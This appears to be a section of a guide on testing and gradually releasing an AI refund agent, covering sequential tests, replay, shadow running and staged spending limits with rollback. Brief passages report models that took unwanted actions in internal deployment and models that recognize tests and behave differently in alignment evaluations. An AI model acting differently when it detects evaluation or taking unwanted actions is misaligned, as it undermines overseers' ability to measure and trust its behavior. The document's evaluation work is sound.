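*Stateful CARS* (2026) had too few tasks to settle its comparison of agents. It used 15 customer-service tasks, each in six variants, and a margin of 10 points. The 90 paired runs counted as only 15 independent units. Across all six variants, the average difference was zero, with an interval from −8.9 to +10.0 points. The lower end was just within the margin, but four of the six variants failed when tested separately. The paper therefore treats the question as unresolved and estimates that answering it would take 10 to 100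 times as many tasks.

Repeating a request can reveal that an agent handles it correctly only some of the time. A request that fails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of passing all five of five repeats and an 11% chance of passing all ten of ten. Mustahsan and colleagues found that estimates of consistency settled after 8 to 16 repeats on structured tasks, but needed at least 32 on complex ones.

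In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87 out of 1) but varied more in the details they supplied (0.69), especially when requests were vague. They succeeded 90.2% of the time where tool order was most consistent and 61.2% where it was least consistent. Variation in the details didn't predict failure, perhaps because much of it was harmless, such as different wording in a search. That finding is a poor guide for refunds, where the details include the amount and the recipient.

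The shop could therefore run each of its 1,000 logged requests once, then run 50 of them, mostly vague ones, ten times each. For those 50, it should compare the tools called, the amount and the recipient, and ignore the wording of the emails.

### Stopping a test early

A *sequential test* lets the shop stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one, the shop keeps a running score that starts at zero:

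- Each correct refund adds ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.0102.
- Each error subtracts ln(0.02/0.01), or about 0.693.
- The agent passes at 2.77 and fails at −1.56.

These boundaries give about the same error risks as the test with 1,000 runs. An agent with no errors passes after 274 refunds, and each error adds about 69 to that number. An agent that makes three errors in the first 54 refunds fails. On average, the test takes about 610 runs if the true error rate is 1% and about 340 if it is 2%. Some tests will run past 1,000, so the shop should set a maximum and treat an unfinished test as inconclusive.

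Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut trials by 78% in experiments with five models. The shop should calculate its own numbers, because the saving depends on the settings and his worked example gives 109 trials for a fixed test, but his formula gives about 190.

Stopping a test early is valid only with boundaries designed for early stopping. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. An agent with a 2% error rate has about a 4% chance of passing the 1,000-run test. If the shop repeated that test up to five times and accepted any pass, the agent's chance of passing would rise to 17%.

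### What a regression suite misses

A *regression suite* is a fixed set of tests that a team repeats after each change. It provides little evidence about rare errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 refund in 1,000 goes to the wrong person, the shop would need 2,995 runs without such an error. For 1 in 10,000, it would need almost 30,000. Code that allows refunds only to the original card is better protection.

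Short tests can also miss errors that build up over a long session. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, gave models chains of tool calls where each call depended on earlier results. On six-step chains, a small Llama model got 57.2% of calls right when the researchers supplied a correct history, but only 17.9% when it worked from its own earlier results. Short chains understate the damage because an error has fewer later steps to affect.

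The size of that drop is partly due to the scoring, because after one mistake the model could almost never return to the expected values. When Noorain and colleagues gave credit for continuing correctly from the wrong value, the loss was much smaller. Larger models also lost little or nothing on the chains tested.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. After incidents in which a new model took unwanted actions, the company paused the model's internal deployment and built tests from the observed failures. It recommends tests that match the length of real sessions. The shop's tests should therefore include its longest conversations, such as one with a customer who returns three items over several days.

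Agents may also act differently if they recognize a test. OpenAI reports that such recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. An obviously fake order number could reveal a test, so the shop should use real requests with personal details replaced by realistic ones.

### Replay, shadow running and partial release

The shop can move from old requests to live ones without immediately giving the agent control of money.

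| Method | What happens | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The new version handles logged requests with simulated tools | Customers can't respond to its answers |
| Shadow running | Both versions receive live requests, but only the old one acts | Customers respond to the old version |
| Partial release | The new version handles a small share of live requests | Errors reach customers, and evidence accumulates slowly |

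The best evidence on replay comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's reply with one from a new model. It then estimated how often the new model would misbehave after release. The median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which would turn a true rate of 1% into an estimate of 0.67% or 1.5%. The method isn't expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

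Models also identified the realistic conversations as tests less often. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of these replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost all traditional tests.

The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports larger forecasting errors. For one behavior, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Compared with assuming that the old model's rates would continue, replay was more accurate for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 for 11 of the 20, and replay was more accurate for 8 of those. Williams and colleagues found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, including unrealistic tools, and that changes in what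 users asked mattered less.

Better tool simulation can help. In a separate test using 120,000 coding-agent sessions from employees, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, an automated judge found it nearly impossible to distinguish the imitation from the real tools. The shop has an easier task because it can answer order lookups from a saved copy of the order system and record each proposed refund without paying it. The copy must show each order as it was before the original refund, or the agent may correctly refuse to pay twice.

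Shadow running uses current requests and order data and automatically produces paired results. It roughly doubles the cost of model calls, and the shop has to block the new version's payments, emails and changes to shared memory. The comparison becomes less realistic after the first reply because the customer is responding to the old version. If the new version would have asked for a photo but the old one didn't, the customer never sends one.

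Only a live release shows how customers respond to the new version. But if a shop handles 100 refunds a week and sends 5% of them to the new version, that version gets five refunds a week, and a test of 1,000 would take almost four years. A small share can catch crashes and obvious faults, but a small shop can't use it to establish a 1% error rate. The shop should assign each conversation to a single version so that no customer switches versions partway through.

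### From full approval back to the $200 limit

Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to production, and setting higher minimums for agents with more autonomy. The schedule below applies that idea to a refund agent with new weights. It assumes all live refunds go to the new version from stage 2 on.

| Stage | What the new version may do | Evidence needed to move on | Time |
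|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay and shadow | Pay nothing | At most 12 errors in 1,000 replayed requests, then a week in shadow without a serious fault | 1–2 weeks |
| 2. Full approval | Propose refunds, with an employee deciding each one | At most 4 errors in 303 proposals | 3 weeks |
| 3. $50 limit | Pay up to $50 without approval | At most 4 errors in the next 303 refunds, including larger ones that still need approval | 3 weeks |
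| 4. $200 limit | Pay up to $200 without approval | At most 4 errors in the next 303, all checked afterwards; then random checks | 3 weeks, then ongoing |

An employee must grade each proposal before correcting it, and someone should also check a sample of refused requests. Refunds between $50 and $200 need their own count.

The shop should roll back immediately if the agent pays the wrong person or exceeds its limit, or after seven ordinary errors within any group of 303. Rolling back means restoring the old configuration and its saved memory, or requiring approval for every refund if the old version is gone. If a group ends with five or six errors, the shop can repeat that stage once at the same limit.

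With these rules, an agent with a 1% error rate has a 94% chance of passing each live stage and about a 3% chance of a rollback on the first attempt. For an agent with a 3% error rate, those chances are about 6% and 80%. The second agent would make about nine errors in 303 refunds, so at the $50 limit the shop would lose at most about $450 if it checked every payment afterwards.

The vendor could change the model during these roughly ten weeks, so the shop should keep running its endpoint checks and start again if they reveal a change that affects refunds. If nothing changes and the agent still gets 1% of refunds wrong, stages 2 to 4 should produce about nine errors in 909 live refunds. The shop could then say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.7%, the same limit it had from the original ten errors in 1,000.
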